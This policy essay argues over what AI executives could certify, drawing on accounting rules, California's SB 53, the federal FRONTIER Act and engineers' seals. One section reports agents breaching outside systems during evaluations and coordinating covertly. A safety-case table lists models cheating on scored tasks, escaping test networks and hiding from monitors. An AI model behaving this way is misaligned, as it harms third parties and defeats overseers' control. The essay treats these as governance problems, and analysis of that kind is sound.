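People who say "there are no standards yet" may want different things. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether they would support the mandate if good criteria existed. Anyone who wants standards first should say yes, and should be able to say now who ought to write the criteria and by when. People who would still oppose the mandate have another reason, such as cost, competition with China or distrust of regulators. Those may be good reasons, but the accountants' rule doesn't support them.

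### Would the wait ever end?

The most serious objection to waiting for standards is that the people writing them need things only the developers have. Khan says the government lacks access to the models, the latest testing methods and the staff who understand them. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop its methods with the developers and rely on measurements they supply. Khan warns that a neutral law based on benchmarks shaped by industry would in effect be an industry regime. Companies that lose little while no standards exist would then also be well placed to delay the drafting.

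Standards take a long time to write even when nobody is stalling. The AICPA is now revising AT-C 105. In its *Response Template for Exposure Draft of Proposed SSAE* (2026), NASBA, the association of state accountancy boards, agreed that the new text should apply to engagements beginning on or after 15 June 2029, provided that the final version is out by mid-2027. It also objected to the words "when practicable" in a rule about when an accountant must withdraw from a job, because different people might read them differently. If accountants can still argue over "practicable" after decades of practice, agreeing on what "unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm" means could take a very long time.

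Advocates of immediate certification also argue that other fields didn't wait for agreed criteria. In Canadian military aviation, the airworthiness authority can issue special conditions when the recognised codes contain no suitable requirements for certification, according to the Government of Canada's *Special Conditions*. In accounting, the Journal of Accountancy reported that the AICPA proposed changing its rules on reviews because of recent regulations on sustainability reporting.

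Neither example fully supports the advocates' argument. When the codes have a gap, the aviation authority writes a requirement for the particular case, so there is still something to certify against. The AICPA's proposal would let an accountant give a qualified conclusion, or none, when she couldn't do all the work a review needs. That is a sensible change, but it would improve how accountants report that they couldn't finish checking without improving how sustainability is measured.

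A law on reporting cyberattacks supports either side less clearly. Congress passed it in 2022, and Khan points out that four years later there was still no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report. Imposing the duty first did not produce the definition. But a duty that can't take effect until someone defines it puts little pressure on anyone to finish the definition.

Lawmakers could shorten the wait by writing the criteria themselves. The IAASB presumes that criteria set by law are suitable unless something indicates otherwise, so a statute that specified the harms, tests and thresholds would give an accountant much of what she needs. A statute that only repeated "unreasonable risk" would be too vague for that presumption to hold. Congress could also give CAISI a deadline and the power to demand models and test records, which would address most of the complaint that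 developers control the evidence. Executives would at least know what they were certifying, though the thresholds might be wrong and CAISI would have to revise them as models changed.

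## The case for certifying facts and process but not safety

Some claims about an AI company can be judged without new criteria. A court can use records and witnesses to settle whether a company published a document on 3 March, ran a test before a release, or left a bad result out of a report. The middle view is that executives should certify claims like these now, but should not certify that a model is safe.

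People who hold this view accept part of the case for certifying now and part of the case for waiting. They would have a chief executive certify what her company did and what it knows, and would punish her for lying about either. But claims about "facts and process" vary greatly in how easily anyone could check them.

### Six statements, from easiest to hardest

Suppose a developer is about to release a model called M. The chief executive could sign any of these sentences, ordered from easiest to hardest to check.

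| Claim | Draft sentence | Evidence | False if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | "We published version 4 of our frontier AI framework on 3 March, and it is still on our website." | The web page, and a dated copy in an outside archive | The page is missing, shows another version or went up later |
| Compliance | "From 3 March to 31 December we followed version 4, except for the departures listed in Annex A." | Test logs, written approvals, minutes, interviews with staff | Staff skipped or delayed a required step, and Annex A omits it |
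| Disclosure | "Annex B lists every evaluation of M's abilities in cyberattack and biology that we ran or paid for, with the results." | Computing records, contracts and invoices, compared with Annex B | A test is missing, or the annex makes a result look better than it was |
| Controls | "From 3 March to 31 December no model under test reached a system outside our test network." | Network settings, traffic logs, outsiders' attempts to break the barrier | One model got out, even if nobody noticed |
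| Capability | "M cannot break into a well-defended company network without human help." | Tests in which skilled people try hard to bring the ability out | Anyone gets M to do it |
| Acceptable risk | "The remaining risk of catastrophe from M is acceptable." | Estimates of probability, harm and benefit, and a threshold to compare them with | Nobody can tell until somebody sets the threshold |

Publication is worth signing for because it fixes the text a court would use to judge compliance. That is why the sentence gives a version number and a date.

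Whether anyone can check that a company followed its framework depends on how precisely the framework is worded. Almost any testing would satisfy a promise to "test models regularly as appropriate", but a dated log would show whether the company kept a promise to finish the biology tests at least 14 days before release. Staff have to keep the log as they work, because a manager who fills it in after an auditor announces a visit may record what should have happened instead of what did. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, criticises Congress's main bill on frontier AI for lacking such contemporaneous records.

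The annex of departures also matters because, without it, one late test would make the whole sentence false. An honest executive could not sign after an ordinary year with minor lapses.

Disclosure is harder because the executive is claiming that a list is complete. An auditor can check each listed test against the records of that test, but to find missing ones she has to search computing bills, testers' contracts and staff messages. She also needs to know what counts as an evaluation, and whether that includes an engineer spending an afternoon coaxing M into writing malware and writing nothing down. It would help if staff entered each test in a numbered register before starting it, because anyone who later deleted a bad result would leave a gap in the numbers. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for much the same reason. The disclosure sentence is probably the most useful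 of the six to outsiders, who can form their own view of M if they have all the results.

A certification about controls has to address whether they worked as well as what the staff did. A company can prove that it installed a barrier and still be wrong about whether the barrier works. A cautious lawyer would rather have the executive sign "we had a barrier and tested it every month" than certify that it works. The narrower statement is easier to keep true but tells the reader less.

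A claim about capability depends on evidence that isn't in the company's files. M may fail at a task 500 times in testing, then succeed a week after release when a stranger tries a better method. If the executive certified only that "M did not break into the network in the tests we ran", she would be repeating a claim about the tests that she already made by signing for Annex B.

People who hold the middle view would have executives certify the first four sentences, up to and including the one on controls, but not the last two. The company can find out whether each of the first four is true, so an executive who signs a false one has usually either lied or failed to look hard enough. She could investigate the last two as thoroughly as anyone could and still not know whether they are true.

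A certificate could add one sentence about what the executive herself knows: "I know of no test result or written objection from our staff that contradicts what we have published about M's risks." This comes close to a claim about safety without promising that M is safe. If three testers emailed her in May to say that the published summary was wrong, and she signed in June without resolving the point, her statement would be false. Staff might respond by keeping bad news from her, so the certificate would also need a clause like the one in section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that makes officers responsible for ensuring such news reaches them.

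Section 302 also requires executives to make two statements about whether the report is accurate, and investors mainly care about those. An AI certificate that covered only controls would be weaker because it would have no equivalent of them.

### What California already requires

California turned several of these claims into company duties with SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence* says large developers must publish a framework covering how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk from their models, protect their systems and govern themselves, and review it every year. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

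The developer must also publish a transparency report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the report must give the results of the company's catastrophic risk assessments, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps the company took under its framework. A company that already includes this information in a system card, the document many developers issue with a new model, meets this requirement.

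This duty is narrower than the disclosure sentence in the table because it covers only assessments that the company carried out under its own framework. If a research team ran a cleverer test on its own initiative and got an alarming result, the company could argue that the result didn't belong in the report.

SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so a company can violate the ban with a false statement it believed. In this respect the ban is stricter than the perjury clause in earlier versions of SB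 1047, which covered only knowing falsehoods.

Before passing SB 53, lawmakers added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. A $1 million penalty is small for a company that spends billions of dollars on its models.

All these duties fall on the company. SB 53 has no counterpart to the signed statement of compliance in SB 1047. If a company misdescribes its testing, the state can fine the company, but no named officer will have vouched for the description.

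A ban on false statements may also encourage companies to say less. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that companies now have an incentive to avoid talking about catastrophic risk because any remark might count as misleading. The exemption should protect most honest remarks, but the commenter has a point about voluntary statements such as interviews and blog posts. The concern doesn't apply to a mandatory certificate, because the executive has to answer set questions in set words. Requiring the statement therefore strengthens the ban on false ones.

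Other states are following. New York's RAISE Act, which also requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Illinois lawmakers have passed a frontier safety bill too, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes, and the state's SB 315 provides for audits. But an audit doesn't require an executive to sign anything, so a legislature that wants an officer to answer for the facts has to require that separately.

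### The FRONTIER Act: an auditor, a verifier and no executive

The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that Germer criticises, comes closest to separating facts from judgement. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) assigns facts and judgement to different outsiders.

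Section 4 covers the conduct of large developers, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years. Each must publish a frontier AI framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it did. The auditor reports whether the company "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assesses internal controls, including how much authority the company has given the senior staff in charge of the framework. The lead auditor signs the report. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

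The FRONTIER Act's audit is nearly what supporters of the middle view want, except that no executive takes part. Under section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the auditor tests a statement from management. Under the FRONTIER Act, the auditor starts from the framework and the company's files, and no officer has to state beforehand that the company complied. Adding an officer's signature would take about one sentence of drafting and create little extra work for the auditor, who has to check the same facts anyway.

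The bill also bans false statements, but less broadly than California does. The ban in section 4 covers only the transparency report a developer publishes with a new model, and only statements the developer knows are inaccurate or will give a false impression. It exempts statements the developer made reasonably and in good faith, though that exemption adds little because the ban already requires knowledge.

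Section 5 deals with whether the framework is good enough. It applies to very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each must retain an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO judges whether the framework, the company's governance, its monitoring and its response to the risks it finds are adequate for "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The IVO must report at least every six months, and its work includes models that the company uses only internally.

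Under the bill's definition, mitigation is acceptable if it is adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This is better than leaving "acceptable" undefined because it specifies what the IVO should compare, but it doesn't specify how to make the comparison.

Suppose two IVOs agree that a model will bring $50 billion of benefits and that the worst catastrophe it could cause would cost $10 trillion. One puts the chance of that catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, so the expected loss is $1 billion and the model passes easily. The other puts it at 1 in 100, so the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails. The definition provides no way to choose between these estimates. It also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, and it ignores whether the people who benefit are the people at risk. Commerce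 could fix some of this through regulations, since the bill directs it to set minimum requirements for assessments and to approve each IVO's methods.

The IVO's lead partner first signs the report, certifying that it is accurate and leaves out nothing material, and that the IVO was qualified, had no conflicts of interest, and followed the regulations. The report contains a judgement, but these certifications are largely about facts and process. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it has done, or plans to do, about the IVO's recommendations. Within seven days of receiving that description, the partner signs an opinion stating the IVO's "professional judgment" on whether those actions are adequate for acceptable mitigation. So the bill does require an outsider to sign a claim about whether the danger is under control.

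None of the bill's nine sections requires an officer of the developer to certify anything. The company has to file a yearly registration naming people the government can contact, which is much less than having someone vouch for a fact. A company that misleads the government about its response to an IVO's report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day.

The bill's only criminal penalty is in section 8, which lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone who wilfully breaks such an order, or directs someone else to, can go to prison for up to 10 years. An executive could therefore be jailed under the bill for defying an order to switch a model off, but not for claiming falsely that her company had followed its framework. (Existing federal law on lying to government agencies would still apply.)

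Supporters like the bill because it leaves technical standards out of the statute. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that licensed IVOs can keep up with changing capabilities and practices better than detailed statutory standards can. Fathom, a group that supports independent verification, praises the bill for setting one public standard while letting verifiers compete to improve their methods. That approach is reasonable if verifiers compete on rigour. But the developer chooses its IVO, and a developer with several to choose from might prefer the one that finds 1 in 10,000. To guard against this, the bill requires Commerce to revoke an IVO's licence if the models it verified turn out not to be acceptable, unless the IVO warned of the problem and the developer ignored the warning.

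Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the private market for this work will take years to build, while the bill would override state laws immediately. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan has since released a summary of an updated version that would let more protective state laws survive. The summary came out on 19 November, and the full text was still unpublished ten days later.

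LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one. Democrats will control both chambers then, after the elections described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Reintroducing the bill would be a natural time to add an officer's certificate.

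### A framework with two readings

The compliance sentence works only if people can agree on what the framework required. A framework might say, "Models with high cyberattack ability require safeguards against acting on their own, in cases of long unsupervised work." If the company rated M high on cyberattack ability and released it without the safeguards, critics could complain that it had broken its own rules. The company could reply that the clause never applied because M can't work unsupervised for long, while conceding that the wording is ambiguous.

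Whether the company followed its framework depends on how the last phrase is read. The critics read it as describing when the safeguards should operate, while the company reads it as a condition for needing them at all. Better records of what the staff did wouldn't settle this, because nobody disputes what they did. Under SB 53, the company's claim that it complied would probably be exempt if its reading was reasonable and held in good faith, so a company could benefit from having written its framework badly.

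Contract law partly remedies this, because courts often read an unclear clause against the party that wrote it. But a court trying an executive for a crime would be more likely to read it in her favour, so the certificate itself should address unclear clauses. Companies already publish with their accounts the main accounting policies they chose where the rules allow a choice. An AI company could similarly list each clause of its framework that it had to interpret, the reading it used and the date it settled on that reading. The executive would certify this list too. Critics could still object to the company's reading of the cyberattack clause, but they would know about it before the release, and the company couldn't come up with it afterwards.

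### A benchmark that moves

An executive can also sign a true statement of compliance because her company has changed its rules. Two Anthropic documents show how this could happen. Anthropic says that it uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulation, and that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, is voluntary and describes what the company believes best practice should be. When Anthropic published the compliance framework, it wrote that SB 53 would ensure that developers' safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later".

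In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the new version dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. An Anthropic officer who certified in January and again in March that the company was following its policy could have been telling the truth both times, even though the policy had changed in between.

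Anthropic made this change publicly, to a policy that no law required it to have. Companies need to be able to revise their frameworks, because testing methods improve and models acquire abilities that nobody planned for. A company that could never change its framework would promise very little in it. But certifying that "we followed our framework" does not show whether the framework became weaker during the year.

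A certificate can deal with some of this by naming the version in force on the first day of the year and listing every later change that removed or loosened a commitment. It should also name the document, so that an executive can't certify compliance with the legal framework and let readers assume she means the stricter voluntary one. The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to publish its reasons for a material change within 30 days of making it. A company could therefore weaken its framework, release a model the next day and publish its reasons weeks later. Requiring notice before the change takes effect would prevent this.

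Even with notice, the company decides how strict its framework is. The FRONTIER Act would limit that freedom by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for every framework. An executive's certificate would then refer partly to requirements that her company didn't write and couldn't change.

### An isolated test that wasn't isolated

Events in the summer of 2026 tested the sentence about controls. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI said the breach happened during an internal evaluation that prompts models to pursue advanced hacking, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A statement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan quoted a lawmaker who said the system had reached places "it was never supposed to touch".

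METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. In a similar case, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

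"These agents cannot reach outside systems" is a specific claim about a control, and it would have been false at both companies. Showing this doesn't require a theory of acceptable risk, because the evidence was in message logs and network records of the kind investigators use after any break-in. This supports the view that certificates should include claims about controls but not claims about safety.

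The Hugging Face incident also shows how an honest executive can sign a false statement. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and OpenAI worked out on the 20th that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). An OpenAI officer who signed the controls sentence on 15 July would have been wrong, perhaps without knowing it. If she didn't know, she would have committed no offence under a law that punishes only knowing falsehood. If the law also required her belief to be reasonable, a court would ask what she had done to check, including whether anyone had tried to break out of the test network and whether an alarm would have sounded if an agent did.

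It may be better for an executive to certify that outsiders tried to defeat the barrier on stated dates, that they failed or the company fixed what they found, and that the company knows of no escape. She could also promise to correct the certificate within days if she learns of an escape. She would no longer be certifying that nothing got out, but she would have had to commission an attack on the barrier before signing, which might have found the hole.

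Lawmakers can also write a definition that leaves out the event they have in mind. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", as Broadband Breakfast notes, and only systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face breach began during a test of a model that OpenAI hadn't released. Under that bill, an executive could perhaps have truthfully certified that her company had no incident to report. The FRONTIER Act lists "loss of control" of a model as a reportable incident and doesn't exclude tests, but it never defines the phrase.

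### A truthful certificate for a dangerous model

An executive could sign every statement the middle view allows and still release a very dangerous model. Suppose tests show that M gives a novice substantial help in making a pathogen. The company lists the result in Annex B. Its framework requires the board to weigh such results before a release, and the board does so and approves the release. If the barriers around the test network also held all year, everything the chief executive signs is true.

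Someone who holds the middle view can reply that the truth is now on record for others to act on, but they can act on it only if they can see it. The FRONTIER Act allows a developer to redact parts of a published report to protect public safety, and detailed results about pathogens are obvious candidates. The government would get the full version, but the bill lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model only if the risk is imminent. A developer whose IVO finds its safeguards inadequate must say what it plans to do about them, but could still release the model unless Commerce's regulations made the corrections compulsory. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that the bill lets companies decide whether to release their own dangerous models.

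In finance, disclosure alone does much to protect investors, because those who dislike what they read in the accounts can sell their shares. People who might die in an epidemic have no comparable way to protect themselves. The certificate helps them only if it reaches somebody with the power to stop the release, and that person must still decide how much risk is too much.

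## The case for certifying a professional judgement, as engineers do

Engineers routinely decide how much risk is acceptable, and many sign for the decision. In the United States, a licensed engineer who approves a bridge design puts her seal on the drawings, usually a stamp with her name and licence number. Nobody can prove that the bridge will stand for 50 years, but people trust it enough to drive over it.

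Supporters of the fourth view want someone at an AI company to certify, as engineers do, that in her professional judgement a model is safe enough for a stated use. This goes further than the middle view, because the signer has to say whether the danger is acceptable. But it asks less of her than a bare certificate of safety, because she would be held responsible only if her opinion was dishonest or careless.

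### What an engineer states by sealing

State rules generally let an engineer seal work only if she was in "responsible charge" of it. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) follows a model law for the states in defining this as "direct control and personal supervision of engineering work". NSPE interprets this to mean that the engineer has to take part from conception to completion, and make the engineering decisions herself or direct the people who make them. Reviewing and approving finished drawings isn't enough.

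A licensing board can check some of this from paperwork. *N.J. Admin. Code § 13:40-9.1* requires the engineer in charge to keep records showing that she regularly and effectively supervised her subordinates. Under the Washington Administrative Code, an engineering company must name a registered engineer to be in responsible charge of its engineering in the state.

When two engineers divide responsibility for a project, some of it can be left to neither. The State of Minnesota describes a building whose main engineer took responsibility only up to the tops of the footings and piers, while the engineer for the precast concrete above them took responsibility for the separate components. These were fairly ordinary boundaries, but a reviewer found that nobody was in responsible charge of the structure as a whole. The people running the project quickly fixed this. An AI company could easily make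 the same mistake if one person signed for the biology tests and another for the test network, but nobody signed for the model.

The engineer's opinion about the design is harder to check than her supervision. Under section 6735.5 of the California Business and Professions Code, which the legislature added in 1986, an engineer who uses the word "certify" gives "an expression of professional opinion" about the facts or findings in question, not a guarantee.

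The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which has engineers certify levees, has been less clear. NSPE wants it to remove "certify", "guarantee", "warranty" and similar words from its levee rule because courts may misread them. NSPE also wants levee boards, owners and operators to bear the liability. As a society of engineers, it has an obvious interest in limiting engineers' liability, but it has a point, since an engineer who inspects a levee can't stop the owner from neglecting it later. NSPE applies the same principle to contracts, saying that engineers shouldn't take on responsibility for things they have no authority or control over.

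### A beam with a factor of two

Suppose an engineer designs a steel beam to hold up part of an office floor. The beam is 20 feet long and rests on a column at each end. The floor, the people and the furniture together put at most 1,500 pounds on each foot of it, or 30,000 pounds in all. The load bends the beam most at the middle. For an evenly loaded beam of this kind, the bending effect there is wL²/8, where w is the load per foot and L is the length:

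1,500 × 20² ÷ 8 = 75,000 foot-pounds

She chooses a beam that can resist 150,000 foot-pounds. Dividing the capacity by the load effect gives a safety factor of 2. One common American method for steel requires a factor of at least 1.67 for bending, so she could have chosen a beam with a capacity of about 125,000 foot-pounds.

The spare strength allows for steel that varies from batch to batch, loads that differ from predictions and small construction errors. The people who write building codes can set a sensible minimum because engineers have broken many beams in laboratories and observed many buildings in use.

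The engineer seals the drawings to give her opinion that this beam, made of this steel, can carry 1,500 pounds a foot with the margin that the code requires. She doesn't promise that it will never fail. If a tenant fills the office with safes that bring the load to 3,200 pounds a foot, the beam may well give way, but her opinion was still right because it was about a smaller load.

She could also be wrong without the beam failing. If she misread the length as 15 feet, she would calculate a bending effect of about 42,000 foot-pounds. She might then choose a beam with a capacity of 80,000 foot-pounds and think she had a safety factor of 1.9. The real length is 20 feet, so the factor is 1.07. The beam might hold for decades because the office is never full, but another engineer could show within minutes that she shouldn't have sealed the drawings.

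Building codes don't settle every design question, and for an unusual structure an owner or a building department may have a second engineer review the design. If something goes wrong, a court asks whether the first engineer used the skill and care that a competent engineer would ordinarily use in the same circumstances. Lawyers call this the standard of care, and an engineer can meet it and still be mistaken.

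An engineer can refuse to sign, and sometimes has to. In NSPE's *Competence to Certify Arms Storage Rooms* (1998), an Army official asks a civil engineer who manages buildings at a US Army base to certify that its weapons storage meets long and detailed security regulations. The engineer has no significant training in those regulations. Under NSPE's code of ethics, engineers must not sign for subjects in which they lack competence, so he should refuse, even if that is awkward.

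### Two walkways and a gas main

On 17 July 1981, a fourth-floor walkway in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell onto the walkway below it, and both fell into a crowded atrium. The collapse killed 114 people and injured more than 200 (Hoke, 2011). Federal investigators concluded that the most probable cause was weak connections between the walkway's beams and the steel rods that held it up (NIST, 2011).

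The original design hung both walkways from the same long rods. The fabricator proposed using shorter rods and hanging the lower walkway from the upper one, which roughly doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. STRUCTURE magazine recounts that Daniel Duncan, an engineer at the design firm, approved the change and vouched for it without doing what he later admitted was needed to confirm it. The firm's technician checked the connections less closely than its policy required, and neither Duncan nor Jack Gillum, the firm's senior engineer, reviewed the shop drawings that showed the change.

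After the collapse, investigators could compare the walkways with a building code. According to STRUCTURE magazine, they found that the connections were carrying significantly less load that evening than the Kansas City code required them to bear. The engineers therefore couldn't blame an unforeseeably large crowd.

Missouri's licensing board filed a complaint in February 1984, according to the timeline in *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse*. After a 27-day hearing, a tribunal issued 442 pages of findings that the engineers Duncan and Gillum and their firm had been grossly negligent. The two men lost their Missouri licences and the firm lost its authority to practise there, but nobody went to prison. The board didn't have to prove that either engineer knew the connections were weak, whereas a prosecutor in a perjury case would have to prove knowledge. The main attraction of the engineers' model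 for AI is that it can penalise carelessness without making every mistake a crime.

Massachusetts once exempted utility work such as replacing gas mains from its usual requirement for a licensed engineer's approval. On 13 September 2018, a crew working for a gas company in the state's Merrimack Valley was replacing an old main. Sensors that helped control the pressure were still connected to the old pipe, and when the pressure in it dropped, the equipment sent far too much gas into the pipes serving people's homes. The fires and explosions killed one person. By the end of the year, the state had passed a law requiring an engineer's approval for gas work that could put the public at material risk.

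NSPE campaigns against such exemptions, which it says exist to varying degrees in 53 US states and territories, but it concedes that a licence "doesn't guarantee safety or eliminate risks". Nobody can know whether a licensed engineer would have noticed the sensors in Massachusetts, and two licensed engineers missed the weak connections in Kansas City.

### Software engineers never got a seal

Computing once looked likely to follow engineering. In the 1990s the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computer scientists, worked with another professional society to try to define software engineering as a profession. ACM's governing council came out against licensing in 1999, and ACM left the joint effort the next year because the effort had become too closely tied to licensing. ACM thought people didn't yet know enough about making software reliable for a licence to mean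 much, and that the public might trust a licensed engineer's software more than it deserved.

The council that sets engineering licensing exams for the states introduced one in software engineering in 2013 and dropped it in 2019 because so few people took it. Companies could sell nearly any software without a licensed engineer's approval, so most programmers had little to gain from passing.

A legislature could fix the shortage of candidates by requiring a licensed person's signature before a frontier model's release. That requirement wouldn't solve the problem that worried ACM, because examiners would still need to know what a competent AI safety officer ought to know and be able to tell when an answer is wrong.

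### A signed safety case

The nearest equivalent in AI to an engineer's sealed drawings is a safety case. Anthropic uses the UK AI Safety Institute's definition, under which a safety case is a step-by-step argument from evidence, which readers can follow and ought to find convincing, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The claim covers only that application and environment, much as an engineer's claim about a beam covers only the stated load. Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee of safety is probably infeasible, and that a safety case should ideally put a limit on the probability of a catastrophe. It published only sketches of such arguments and said that a full safety case could easily run to hundreds of pages.

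*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk. A safety case therefore still relies on the word "unacceptable", which gives accountants so much trouble, but the signer has to set out the reasons for her judgement, and other people can challenge them.

OpenAI took a step in this direction on 28 September 2026 with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores it gets on tasks. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework for them.

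A safety case has a claim, an argument and evidence. Suppose the claim is "Until 30 November, training run R will not cause serious harm outside the company." The argument might have three steps, which match the areas in OpenAI's guidelines: alignment (getting a model to act as people intend), containment and monitoring.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
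| Training does not teach the model to attack outside systems | Reviews of the training tasks and of how they are scored | A task on which the model can score well by cheating |
| If it tries anyway, it cannot leave the test network | Records of skilled people and other models trying to get out | A connected service that nobody thought to attack |
| If it gets out, staff stop it before it does serious harm | Tests of the alarms, and response times | A model that hides what it is doing from the monitors |

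The argument matters as much as the evidence. Suppose each of three steps has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a million. But a model that has learned to attack outside systems may also be good at escaping and hiding. If the second step fails half the time once the first has failed, and the third fails half the time once both have, the chance rises to 1 in 400. Treating the failures as unrelated would then understate the risk by a factor of 2,500, even if every number in the evidence were sound. Someone has to judge how closely the failures are related, and by signing she would mostly be certifying that judgement.

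OpenAI's guidelines already include many of the checks and responsibilities that accompany an engineer's seal. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the process. Someone who did not write the safety case writes a dissent that looks for flaws in it and gives a separate view of the risk, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The senior leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the safety case and for responding to incidents. If a new problem could invalidate the safety case, the company must start its plan for pausing the affected runs.

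The dissent resembles peer review, the veto resembles an engineer's refusal to sign, and the leader in charge of the run has something like responsible charge. But these are rules OpenAI set for itself, and it was still putting them into practice. They neither require a leader to sign a public statement nor attach a legal penalty to carelessness. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that they cover only reinforcement learning and leave out deployment, when most people would encounter the model. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews at later stages too, and listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

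### No code to design to

The engineer who sealed the beam didn't choose the safety factor of 1.67, but an AI officer who signed a safety case would have to decide for herself how much margin was enough or accept a figure from her employer. She also might not have a good unit to measure it in.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December, describes OpenAI's proposal for shared safety standards. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards whenever their models were about to pass a set level of ability. OpenAI would measure ability using several evaluations, but largely by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Structural engineers already share units of measurement, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between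 companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

Engineers sometimes build things that no code covers. Safety cases suit such projects because the builder has to argue from the particular design rather than point to a rule. But the designer of an unusually long bridge can still rely on physics and test a scale model. Steel behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, but an AI model may not. OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognise that they are in a test.

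Safety engineers and AI researchers are also still working out what a good safety case for AI looks like. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe the debate about these safety cases as "nascent". The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, praises OpenAI's guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about the habit of listing risks, presumably because a list omits dangers that nobody has thought of.

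Without settled practice, a court would struggle to say what a competent safety officer would have done in a close case. It might compare her with her counterparts at the few other frontier developers, who could all be doing too little. The most blatant failures would be easier to judge. Duncan vouched for a connection without checking it, which is clearly wrong even without a detailed code. An officer who certified that the test network was secure when nobody had tried to break out of it would have made much the same mistake.

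### No licence to lose

An engineer who seals bad drawings can lose her licence to practise. AI safety officers aren't licensed, so if one signs carelessly, the most that employers in the field can do is stop hiring her.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued in The Atlantic that AI labs should run like nuclear plants. In the United States, the people who operate a reactor's controls need individual federal licences. Individual licences like these may suit AI better than a general licence for software engineers, because the government would need to license perhaps a few dozen people at a handful of companies, for one job, rather than get every programmer to sit an exam.

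A licensing board would also need records to hold a hearing. The Missouri tribunal had shop drawings to ask about, so it could find that two engineers hadn't looked at them. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) warn that the secrecy of many AI companies makes it hard to verify their safety claims or establish who is liable for harm. They propose better safety documentation, drawing on liability rules from nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare.

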